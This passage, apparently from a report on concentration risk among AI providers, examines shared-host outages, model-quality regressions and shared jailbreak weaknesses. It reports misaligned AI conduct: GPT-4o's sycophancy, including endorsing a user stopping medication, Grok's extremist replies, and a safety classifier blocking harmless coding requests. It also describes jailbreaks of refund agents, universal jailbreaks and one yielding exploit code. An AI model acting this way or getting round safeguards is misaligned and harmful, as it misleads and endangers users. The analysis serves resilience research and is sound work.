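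Of the three, only SpaceXAI has named a place. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), it apologised to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners" for an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It did not name the partners, but Anthropic is an obvious candidate. In May, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with over 220,000 GPUs, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes agreements covering both Colossus and a newer site, Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

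Claude and Grok began to fail within seven minutes of each other. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" but did not say whose infrastructure. The trouble affected particular models, which would fit either a loss of some of Anthropic's hardware or a bad update to the software serving those models. An automatically written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions error messages telling Claude's users that the service was overloaded, which also fits a sudden loss of machines.

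If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, Grok should not be running there, so a common failure would have had to hit Colossus II or something both sites depend on, such as a network link. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, but that does not rule out a shared cause, because Anthropic rents computing from other companies and could have moved work to them. A shared cause is likely on this evidence, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

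There is much less reason to tie OpenAI's failure to Memphis, because it began 80 minutes after Claude's and OpenAI described it as a routing error. Articles from that week say that none of the companies had published a detailed explanation, but OpenAI's incident page is now labeled "Write-up published".

ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that some users on X suggested a domino effect, in which people who could not reach Grok or Claude moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The idea is plausible. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* describes rivals getting busier during an earlier ChatGPT outage, though it gives no figures. A surge can also expose a routing fault that stays hidden under normal load. But people try another chatbot within minutes, so the rush should have peaked well before 14:43, unless ordinary morning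 demand in America was adding to it. OpenAI's count of requests per minute between 13:20 and 14:43 would largely settle the question.

If displaced users did contribute, that would be a serious problem for the model, because one provider's failure would make another's more likely just when customers need the backup, even if the two companies shared no equipment.

Notebookcheck's uptime figures, 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, allow a rough test of whether the companies fail independently. If they do, both should be down at once for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or about 2.8 minutes in 90 days. On 3 September they overlapped for at least 34 minutes. But outages come in blocks, so when two overlap, they usually do so for a fairly long time. If every outage lasts an hour, the uptime figures imply about 13 for Claude and eight for ChatGPT in 90 days. If these outages are spread at random,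 at least one pair would overlap in about one 90-day period in ten. If they all happen during a 40-hour working week, when demand is high and engineers are changing things, the chance rises to about one in three.

An overlap between Claude and ChatGPT outages is weak evidence of a link by itself. The start times of the Claude and Grok outages are stronger evidence. If Grok also has 13 outages a quarter, a Claude outage and a Grok outage would begin within seven minutes of each other by chance about once in 14 years, or once in three years if all the outages fall in working hours. These estimates are crude and were made after the event had attracted attention, but they still support a link between Claude and Grok much more than one between either of them and OpenAI. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* is more cautious and describes overlapping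 outages rather than one common outage.

### Rivals on one host

The large clouds provide better-documented cases of shared hosts failing, such as the outages at Amazon and Microsoft in October 2025. Amazon traced its outage to the automated system that maintains the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database, on which many other services depend. Microsoft's began in Azure Front Door, the network that delivers customers' websites and applications to their users. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, Microsoft said an inadvertent configuration change triggered the outage and a software bug disabled the protections meant to catch such a change. Competing companies lost service together because they had bought the same delivery network.

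OpenAI had a similar problem on 23 July 2026, when errors affected ChatGPT, Codex and its API. OpenAI (2026) attributed the errors to network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which it did not name. The provider's maintenance system changed more devices than it should have and removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour after the errors started. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of hostile traffic) switched on in other regions and dropped legitimate traffic. OpenAI's services did not fully recover until nearly seven hours after the first errors.

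The provider was almost certainly Microsoft. Barua (2026) describes a failure in Azure's West US region on the same day and with the same cause, and a wave of outages at software companies that depended on it. Those companies took from a few minutes to more than three hours to acknowledge trouble on their status pages. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected products, so ChatGPT and one of its competitors had trouble at the same time for the same reason.

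It was also OpenAI's third such incident in five days. On 19 July, maintenance on cloud infrastructure reduced the capacity of an internal service in one region, and some people could not load their ChatGPT conversations for about an hour (OpenAI, 2026). Two days later, an infrastructure provider's unintended maintenance affected a login database, and some users could not sign in during two short periods (OpenAI, 2026). Users who were already signed in could continue, and the API kept working. The same kind of cause can therefore affect very different numbers of customers, depending on which component it disrupts.

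Memphis differs from these cases because the host competes with its tenant. SpaceXAI sells Grok against Claude, and either side can end the computing agreements with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has also reserved the right to take the computing back if Anthropic's AI does things that "harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, expects Musk to decide for himself what meets that standard. Outages at a host are usually accidental, but this host could also stop the service on purpose. ZURB's *SpaceX now rents AI compute to Anthropic and Google* names Google, Reflection AI and the coding tool Cursor as other AI tenants of SpaceX. Cursor attributed its own problems on 3 September to Grok and Claude, so a product that offers several companies' models can still lose two of them in one morning.

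Shared hosts considerably raise the risk in the worked example. Take the 20 firms with backups, and suppose that two of the four providers rent from the same host, which causes a tenth of each one's downtime. Both are then down together for at least 0.1 × 0.0023 of the time, or 23 in 100,000. Adding outages that overlap by chance brings the probability that three or more firms are down to about 26 in 100,000, roughly eight times the figure for independent providers. The expected time rises from 17 minutes to more than two hours a year. That is still far below the 80 hours expected without backups, but nearly all of the remaining risk now comes from one pair of providers.

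A firm could avoid that pair if it knew about it. Charlie Dai of the research company Forrester told ITPro that when failures overlap without a clear common cause, businesses cannot judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely a repeat is. He recommends mapping dependencies down to the infrastructure beneath each provider. A stock-market filing made much of this information public for Anthropic and SpaceX. For most pairs of providers, a customer would have to ask, and neither the contract nor the status page is likely to show which region or building handles its requests.

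## What happens when a provider changes a model for the worse?

Customers notice an outage within minutes, even when they cannot tell which company caused it. A change that makes a model's answers worse can go unnoticed for weeks, and the provider may then need more time to find the cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have published accounts of such changes, with enough dates to compare how long each stage took.

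The answers a user gets depend on both the trained model and how the provider runs it. The provider writes a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), chooses settings such as how long the model reasons, and runs the software and chips that compute the answers. A fault in any of these can make the answers worse while the model's name stays the same.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

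On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an updated version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

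OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with changes to memory and fresher training data, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

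The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the trial. The trial missed the problem because users liked being flattered. A large provider has the money for protections such as trial releases, but these catch only faults that users dislike.

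By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the old version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. Its first statement on its website appeared late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI has not said how many people received sycophantic replies. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but that is only an upper limit on the number affected.

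### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped, none of them in the trained models.

The routing error came first. From 5 August, it sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

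On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The compiler bug surfaced at almost the same time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software then picks one at random from the most likely ones. Finding the most likely tokens takes time when the calculation is spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been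 masking the bug until Anthropic's engineers removed it in late August, believing they had fixed the original problem. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch the routing error in its first weeks. Suppose engineers run 500 test questions, and a healthy model gets 80% right. Chance alone gives that score a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and all of those answers are wrong, the score falls by 0.64 points, well within the noise. If 16% go to the wrong servers, it falls by nearly 13 points, which is easy to notice, but only if the test questions take the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

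A single customer would have found the problem even harder to notice. The refund agent that answers 50 questions an hour would have had about ten misrouted questions a day before 29 August, and many of the answers would still have been right. Anthropic could see complaints from all its customers, but it says early reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It opened an investigation in late August, more than three weeks after the problem began.

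Anthropic disclosed the problems in stages. One public notice covered a fault that had affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. By 9 September, Anthropic had also admitted the problems with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, in a notice quoted by Willison (2025). On 12 September, in *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced that it had found the root causes and deployed a mitigation for each. It published the full explanation five days later. The notice Willison quoted gave 4 September as the end of the routing error, but Anthropic later reported that the fix did not reach its whole platform until 16 September, or Amazon's Bedrock service until 18 September. Some customers may therefore have received misrouted answers after Anthropic had declared the problem over.

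Anthropic's customers fared very differently depending on the host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The corrupted output and the compiler bug affected neither platform. Buying Claude from several hosts would have helped a good deal, because the faults were in the serving systems.

### Grok, May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then said late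 on 15 May that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI did not say who was responsible or exactly what the new wording was. This is the only failure described here that clearly fits the legal definition of an integrity failure, because someone tampered with the system.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it updated some code that feeds into the bot and accidentally brought back old instructions. Among other things, these told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and echoed extremist posts.

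xAI's engineers saw the replies the next morning, and the company disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. To find the cause, they tried the bot with different parts of its instructions removed, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. The Grok account acknowledged the posts that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), but the apology and explanation came late on Friday 11 July. In a letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, xAI called the change an "unintended update". It has not published a count of the affected replies for either incident.

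xAI's July explanation does not address why the safeguards it promised in May failed. One possibility is that the new review covered direct edits to the prompt, while the July instructions came in through a code update.

### Claude Code, spring 2026

Claude Code provides the most fully documented case of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, which also affected two related products:

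- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because on the high setting the program sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared to freeze. It restored the old default on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it shipped an update that was meant to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program discard the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude lost track of why it had made its choices and began to repeat itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
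- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The memory bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. InfoQ (2026) explains that staff and the public were running different builds of the program, and that the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code, with access to all the relevant repositories. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6, one of the models customers were then using in Claude Code.

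Stella Laurenzo, from outside Anthropic, measured the decline by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, as InfoQ notes, but the symptoms match closely. A retailer that keeps complete logs of its refund agent could, for example, track how often the agent looks up the returns policy before answering.

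Anthropic has not said how many people the three changes affected. But most users kept the medium default, and the company reset usage limits for every subscriber.

### How long each stage took

Every interval in the table starts on the day the change went live. "At most" means the event happened by the end of the interval, possibly earlier.

| Change | Went live | Company noticed | Company admitted it | Company reversed it |
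|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 3 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Claude routing error | 5 August 2025 | 3 to 4 weeks | 35 days at most | 30 days for the first fix, 44 for the last |
| Claude corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 8 days at most | 23 days at most | 8 days |
| Claude compiler bug | 25 August 2025 | 10 days at most | 15 days at most | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model |
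| Grok's South Africa replies | 14 May 2025 | Not stated | More than 1½ days | A few hours |
| Grok's antisemitic replies | 7 July 2025 | Overnight | 19 hours at most | 16 hours |
| Claude Code's lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Not stated | 50 days | 34 days |
| Claude Code's memory bug | 26 March 2026 | More than a week to find the cause | 28 days | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limit | 16 April 2026 | 4 days at most | 7 days | 4 days |

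The companies reacted fastest to faults that anyone could see. Grok's replies were public and shocking, so xAI had reason to act within hours. Misrouted Claude answers were harder to notice because they looked much like ordinary mediocre ones.

Faults that produce error messages tend to end sooner. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change that reduced the success rate of requests to one of its models and raised error rates in ChatGPT's search feature. The whole episode lasted 55 minutes, including the rollback, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Anthropic's routing error lasted nearly 800 times as long before the company deployed its first fix. These are only two incidents, and some errors last longer than an hour, but engineers can monitor error rates and have few comparable measures of answer quality.

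Sometimes a provider knows that a change has made answers less accurate and releases it anyway. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free and Go plans, to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model OpenAI offered in August. Its answers were about 12% shorter. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. Its score on a mental-health test fell by about three points, roughly twice what chance would explain if both versions' scores were equally uncertain.

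OpenAI published these results, but a person using the free plan would have to read an annex to a technical report to learn about the change. The change may be better for someone who disliked the flattery, but probably isn't for someone asking about drug interactions.

### When staying on a fixed version helps

API customers can often keep their software on a dated version of a model when the provider releases a new one, a practice called version pinning. Pinning would have done little about the nine changes in the table, because only the GPT-4o update altered the trained model.

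OpenAI's account of that update covers only ChatGPT, where users received the new GPT-4o automatically and could not stay on the old one. A retailer whose refund agent called a dated version through the API should have kept the old behavior, since the update was a separate version for ChatGPT.

The three Claude faults of 2025 were in the servers, the chips' configuration and the compiler. A customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 would still have received misrouted or corrupted answers, because it ran on the same faulty systems. Grok's problems were in the instructions to one bot on X. Companies that used the same model through the API with their own prompts were probably unaffected, but people on X could not choose a version.

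In the Claude Code case, pinning the model would not have helped either, because the changes affected older models as well as new ones. Pinning the version of Claude Code might have helped, because Anthropic delivered at least some of the changes and fixes in numbered releases. Users could also have set the reasoning effort back to high, and Anthropic had told them about the new default in a message inside the program. The API was unaffected, so a company that had built its own coding agent on it would have avoided these problems.

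A business that wants to avoid sudden changes therefore has to control the prompt, the settings and the software around the model, as well as the model's version. Even then, it depends on the provider's servers. A pinned version also keeps its flaws, and the provider will eventually retire it.

Customers usually rely on the provider to undo a bad change. A large provider can do this for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. If thousands of companies had installed a flawed open-weight model on their own servers, each would have had to replace it, and some would never have heard that they should. But the provider must first work out which change to reverse. OpenAI had one obvious candidate. Anthropic's engineers in 2025 faced several overlapping changes, and did not immediately connect the rise in complaints on 29 August with the load change made that day.

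### What Microsoft's incident records show

These cases are a poor guide to how common bad answers are, because companies publish long explanations only for faults that attracted attention. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* uses Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, so its data end before any of the cases above and before OpenAI released GPT-4o.

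Of the high-severity incidents that the researchers examined in detail, 14.5% were invalid inferences, in which the service returned wrong content without reporting an error. Most of these (10.7% of all the incidents) were poor or meaningless answers. In the other 3.8%, content filters let harmful material through or blocked harmless requests. Degraded performance made up 49.8% of the incidents and failed deployments 35.7%, so stoppages, slowdowns and failed launches outnumbered bad content by about six to one.

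The true ratio is probably lower. An incident is recorded only if a person or a monitor notices it, and bad answers are the kind of fault most likely to go unnoticed. The researchers also classified each incident only by its main symptom, so an outage that produced some wrong answers would count only as an outage.

People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The figure covers every kind of incident, so it does not prove that monitors miss bad answers. The researchers give no separate figure for invalid inferences, though they say users often report them. Another explanation they offer is that about 46% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. For every 100 incidents that monitors reported,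 there were about 26 different monitors, compared with 74 in other services. The generative AI monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%).

Monitoring may have improved since, as automatic monitors caught 74% in Microsoft's spring 2025 study. But that study covered a single platform, so comparing the two figures doesn't fairly measure progress.

Generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate, 72% longer than the 0.65 for other incidents. These units cannot be converted into hours because Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish real durations. Generative AI incidents took longer for every type of repair, partly because one symptom can have several causes. For example, strange output from a model may come from a bad configuration, a bug in the code or a worn-out GPU, and engineers have to check each possibility.

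Rolling back to an earlier version resolved 15.2% of the serious incidents. Code fixes resolved 7.6%, even though code bugs caused 21.5%, because engineers under pressure choose the quickest way to restore the service and fix the underlying bug later. This can leave a hidden fault in place, as Anthropic's December workaround did for eight months.

### How one kind of failure becomes the other

Attempts to make a service faster can make its answers worse, and four of Anthropic's six faults arose this way. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort because users complained that the program froze, and it accepted slightly poorer answers as a result. The memory bug came from an attempt to make resuming idle sessions cheaper and quicker. In 2025, a speed optimisation caused the corrupted output, and an approximate method that Anthropic used because it was faster triggered the compiler bug.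 Anthropic then switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Providers have limited computing capacity and customers who dislike waiting, so they will probably continue to face pressure to sacrifice answer quality for speed. A provider can therefore improve its uptime record partly by giving worse answers.

Stopping a service that gives bad answers also takes away its useful ones. When xAI disabled the Grok bot in July 2025, the ordinary replies stopped along with the antisemitic ones. Google paused an image-generation feature in Google Earth one day after launching it, because some users had posted images that seemed to break its rules. Professionals who used the feature legitimately lost it as well, according to The Indian Express' *Google rolls back AI image generation in Google Earth over policy violations*.

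The largest withdrawal so far, of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, resulted from a US government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak. Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

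Whether the model was faulty is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code. The company argued in June that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government's letter did not give specific details of its concern. The effect on customers was the same whether or not the model was faulty.

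A deployment that ran only on Fable 5 would have been down for 456 hours, about 42 times the downtime that 99.5% uptime allows in a quarter. Buying the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft made no difference, because Anthropic had to restore access there too. During the routing error, by contrast, customers on those platforms were much better off. The damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order six months after launch would have been far more disruptive.

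When Fable 5 came back, it had a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notification. A programmer may therefore get answers to two similar questions from models of different ability.

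A faulty update can also stop machines altogether. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective file to Falcon, software that runs on its customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. The file also reached customers who had deliberately stayed on an older version of Falcon, because CrowdStrike sent that kind of update separately from new versions of the program.

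AI providers have had smaller versions of this problem. OpenAI describes a configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service, which then could not retrieve the user data it needed. Logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Engineers rolled back the update and restored access. Then a separate bug in the deployment system let an automatic process reapply the update, and everything that depended on the internal service failed again.

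When a service falls back to a weaker model, users get different answers instead of being cut off. ChatGPT routinely does this when Plus and Pro users run out of messages on the main GPT-6 model. It switches them to GPT-6 Luna, which since 29 October has been the version with more factual errors.

A retailer could set up its refund agent in the same way, so that a smaller model takes over when the main one stops responding. If the smaller model answered 100 questions during a two-hour outage and got one in 20 wrong, five shoppers would receive false information. Without it, all 100 would see an apology and know to telephone instead. Most shop owners would accept that trade-off for refund questions, but a pharmacy might not. Either business should record which model wrote each answer, so that staff can find the five shoppers afterwards.

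## What happens when many deployments share one jailbreak or one bias?

A model can also have a flaw from the day its provider releases it, and every deployment built on that model shares the flaw. People hunt for jailbreaks because one that works on one company's agent may work on hundreds of others. Few people look for biases such as a tendency to mark down a certain kind of job applicant, and the people harmed usually see only their own rejections.

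### Why a jailbreak tends to work in many places

Suppose 1,000 shops run refund agents on the same model, and someone finds a message that makes one agent approve refunds its shop does not allow. The message works because of how the model responds to it, so the attacker needs little more than a list of shops with a chat window to use it against the other 999.

A jailbreak message that works on one shop's chatbot may still fail on another that uses the same model, because each shop's software adds its own instructions to the message, and perhaps the shopper's order history. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a message that fails once may succeed on the next try.

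Shops can add their own defences, which differ mainly in how far they rely on the model:

- Instructions in the system prompt, such as a rule to discuss only returns, offer the least protection, because the model has to obey them and a jailbreak can make it stop.
- A separate program can check messages on their way in or out. This helps less if the checker runs on the same model, since the same input may fool both.
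- Limits in ordinary software do not depend on the model at all. If the payment system refunds only real orders from the past 30 days, and never more than the price paid, the agent can promise anything without much money leaving the shop.

Shops that buy the same ready-made support product get the same defences, so a message that gets past the defences at one shop will probably get past them at the others.

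How much a shared model helps attackers depends on their goal. An attacker who wants money from 1,000 shops gains a lot from one message that works on all of them. But an attacker seeking instructions for making a weapon needs only one deployment that will write them, and a market with many different models gives that attacker more chances to find a weak one.

### How many attacks it takes to break a group of models

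Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a way to measure shared weaknesses. For a group of *M* models, they choose what share of the group an attacker wants to break. They then look for *k*, the smallest number of different inputs that together break at least that share. The score, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), is

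SAR = *k* / *M*

Suppose attackers can break every model in a group of ten. SAR is 0.1 if one input breaks all ten, and 1 if each model needs its own input. Testing each model separately would give the same result in both cases, because all ten models break. A low SAR indicates what Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a vulnerability monoculture.

If 1,000 shops use one model and have no defences of their own, a single jailbreak could be enough to compromise them all, which would make the score 0.001. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested groups of different models to see whether models that look separate share weaknesses. They did not test many deployments of one model, or the defences customers add.

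The first experiment used three groups of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. The programs in the least varied group differed only in their random starting values. Those in the most varied group also differed in training and design, and that group had a clearly higher score.

The next experiment tested distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of an existing one (the teacher). Developers often use distillation because it is an inexpensive way to improve a model. The 20 most varied digit programs all learned from one teacher, which had labelled 240,000 images. Afterwards, it took substantially fewer different attacks to break 85% of the programs, although attacks on any single program succeeded about as often as before.

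The researchers then tested three groups of language models. The small group had ten models, the medium group had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the large group had eight models from five developers. They trained the medium and large groups on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of different inputs needed over 100 harmful requests, calculated from the published scores.

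| Target | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models in the medium group | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Any three of those six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All eight models in the large group | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The original models already had a lot in common, since little more than one input was enough to break half of the medium group. Distillation made every group easier to break. Training on DeepSeek-R1 had a larger effect on the large group than training on Opus 4.6 did, but the reverse was true for the medium group.

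The effect may partly reflect weaker models rather than shared weaknesses. The researchers gave a group the maximum score of 1 when they could not break enough of its models, so a score can fall just because each model has become easier to break. In the small group, SAR (for breaking 85% of the models) fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1, while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5.3%, so individual weakening does not seem to explain the whole drop.

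It is less clear that the common teacher is the cause. The main comparison is between each group before and after training, and any further training might weaken a model's safeguards in similar ways. A better comparison would include a group in which every model learned from a different teacher. The results also come from openly available models whose internals the researchers could inspect, so they are weak evidence about the models businesses rent from Anthropic or OpenAI.

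The estimates of *k* can be too high but not too low. Finding the minimum number of inputs takes too much computation, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues choose inputs one at a time, each aimed at the models not yet broken. They prove that for eight models this gives at most about three times the true minimum. The proof assumes that each search finds the best available input, and nobody can measure how close the searches came to doing so.

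If the effect is real, market shares understate how many deployments have the same weaknesses. Usage figures count an open-weight model trained on Claude's answers as a competitor to Claude. A business that buys from two small developers may be getting two models trained on the answers of the same third model.

### What a jailbreak costs, and who can repair it

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers tests of leading models released up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But the expert effort needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from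 ten minutes to seven hours for some models.

This protection is uneven. According to Davies, jailbreaks for biological misuse take about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Capability test scores explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment, which a large provider can spread over many customers.

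By these figures, seven hours spent jailbreaking one well-protected model comes to roughly 25 seconds for each of its 1,000 deployments. If those deployments instead used a variety of weaker models that each took ten minutes to break, reaching all of them would take more than seven hours only if there were more than 42 models. An attacker who needed only one deployment would finish in ten minutes instead of seven hours.

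The comparison probably makes the single provider look better than it should, because the seven-hour figure is for a subject that providers guard heavily. A jailbreak that gets an unearned refund is probably much easier to find.

Once a provider knows about a jailbreak, it can change its safeguards for every customer at once, much as it can roll back a bad update. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. According to security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI blocked those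 specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Central repairs are therefore fast but narrow, and their side effects also reach everyone. For example, Fable 5's new classifier blocked harmless requests.

With an open-weight model, each shop has to install the fix itself. If 1,000 shops take an average of 30 days, they are exposed for 30,000 shop-days in total. If they instead share one provider that fixes the flaw in two days, the total is 2,000.

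But the two days start only when the provider learns of the problem. Researchers report the jailbreaks they find, but thieves don't, and a successful jailbreak produces no error code. A large provider has an advantage in detecting them, because it can notice the same odd message arriving at hundreds of shops, while each shop would see it only once or twice.

### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

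A shared model can also do harm without an attack or a malfunction. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms can make worse decisions overall after they all adopt a more accurate algorithm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

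In a simplified example with invented numbers, Ana, Ben and Carla apply for a job that only Ana can do well. Half the time, a recruiter judges the applications correctly and puts Ana first. The rest of the time, the recruiter ranks them at random. An algorithm works the same way but judges correctly 70% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss Ana only when it ranks her last, which happens 10% of the time (30% × 1/3). If both use their own recruiters, the firm that hires first misses her a third of the time. The second firm then chooses between Ana and one other person and picks wrongly a quarter of the time, so both firms miss her 8.3% of the time (1/3 × 1/4). The recruiters are less accurate than the algorithm, but when one overlooks a candidate, the other evaluates them independently.

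The firms will still choose the algorithm. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring Ana, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| The firm uses | Its rival uses a recruiter | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 45.8% | 40.8% |
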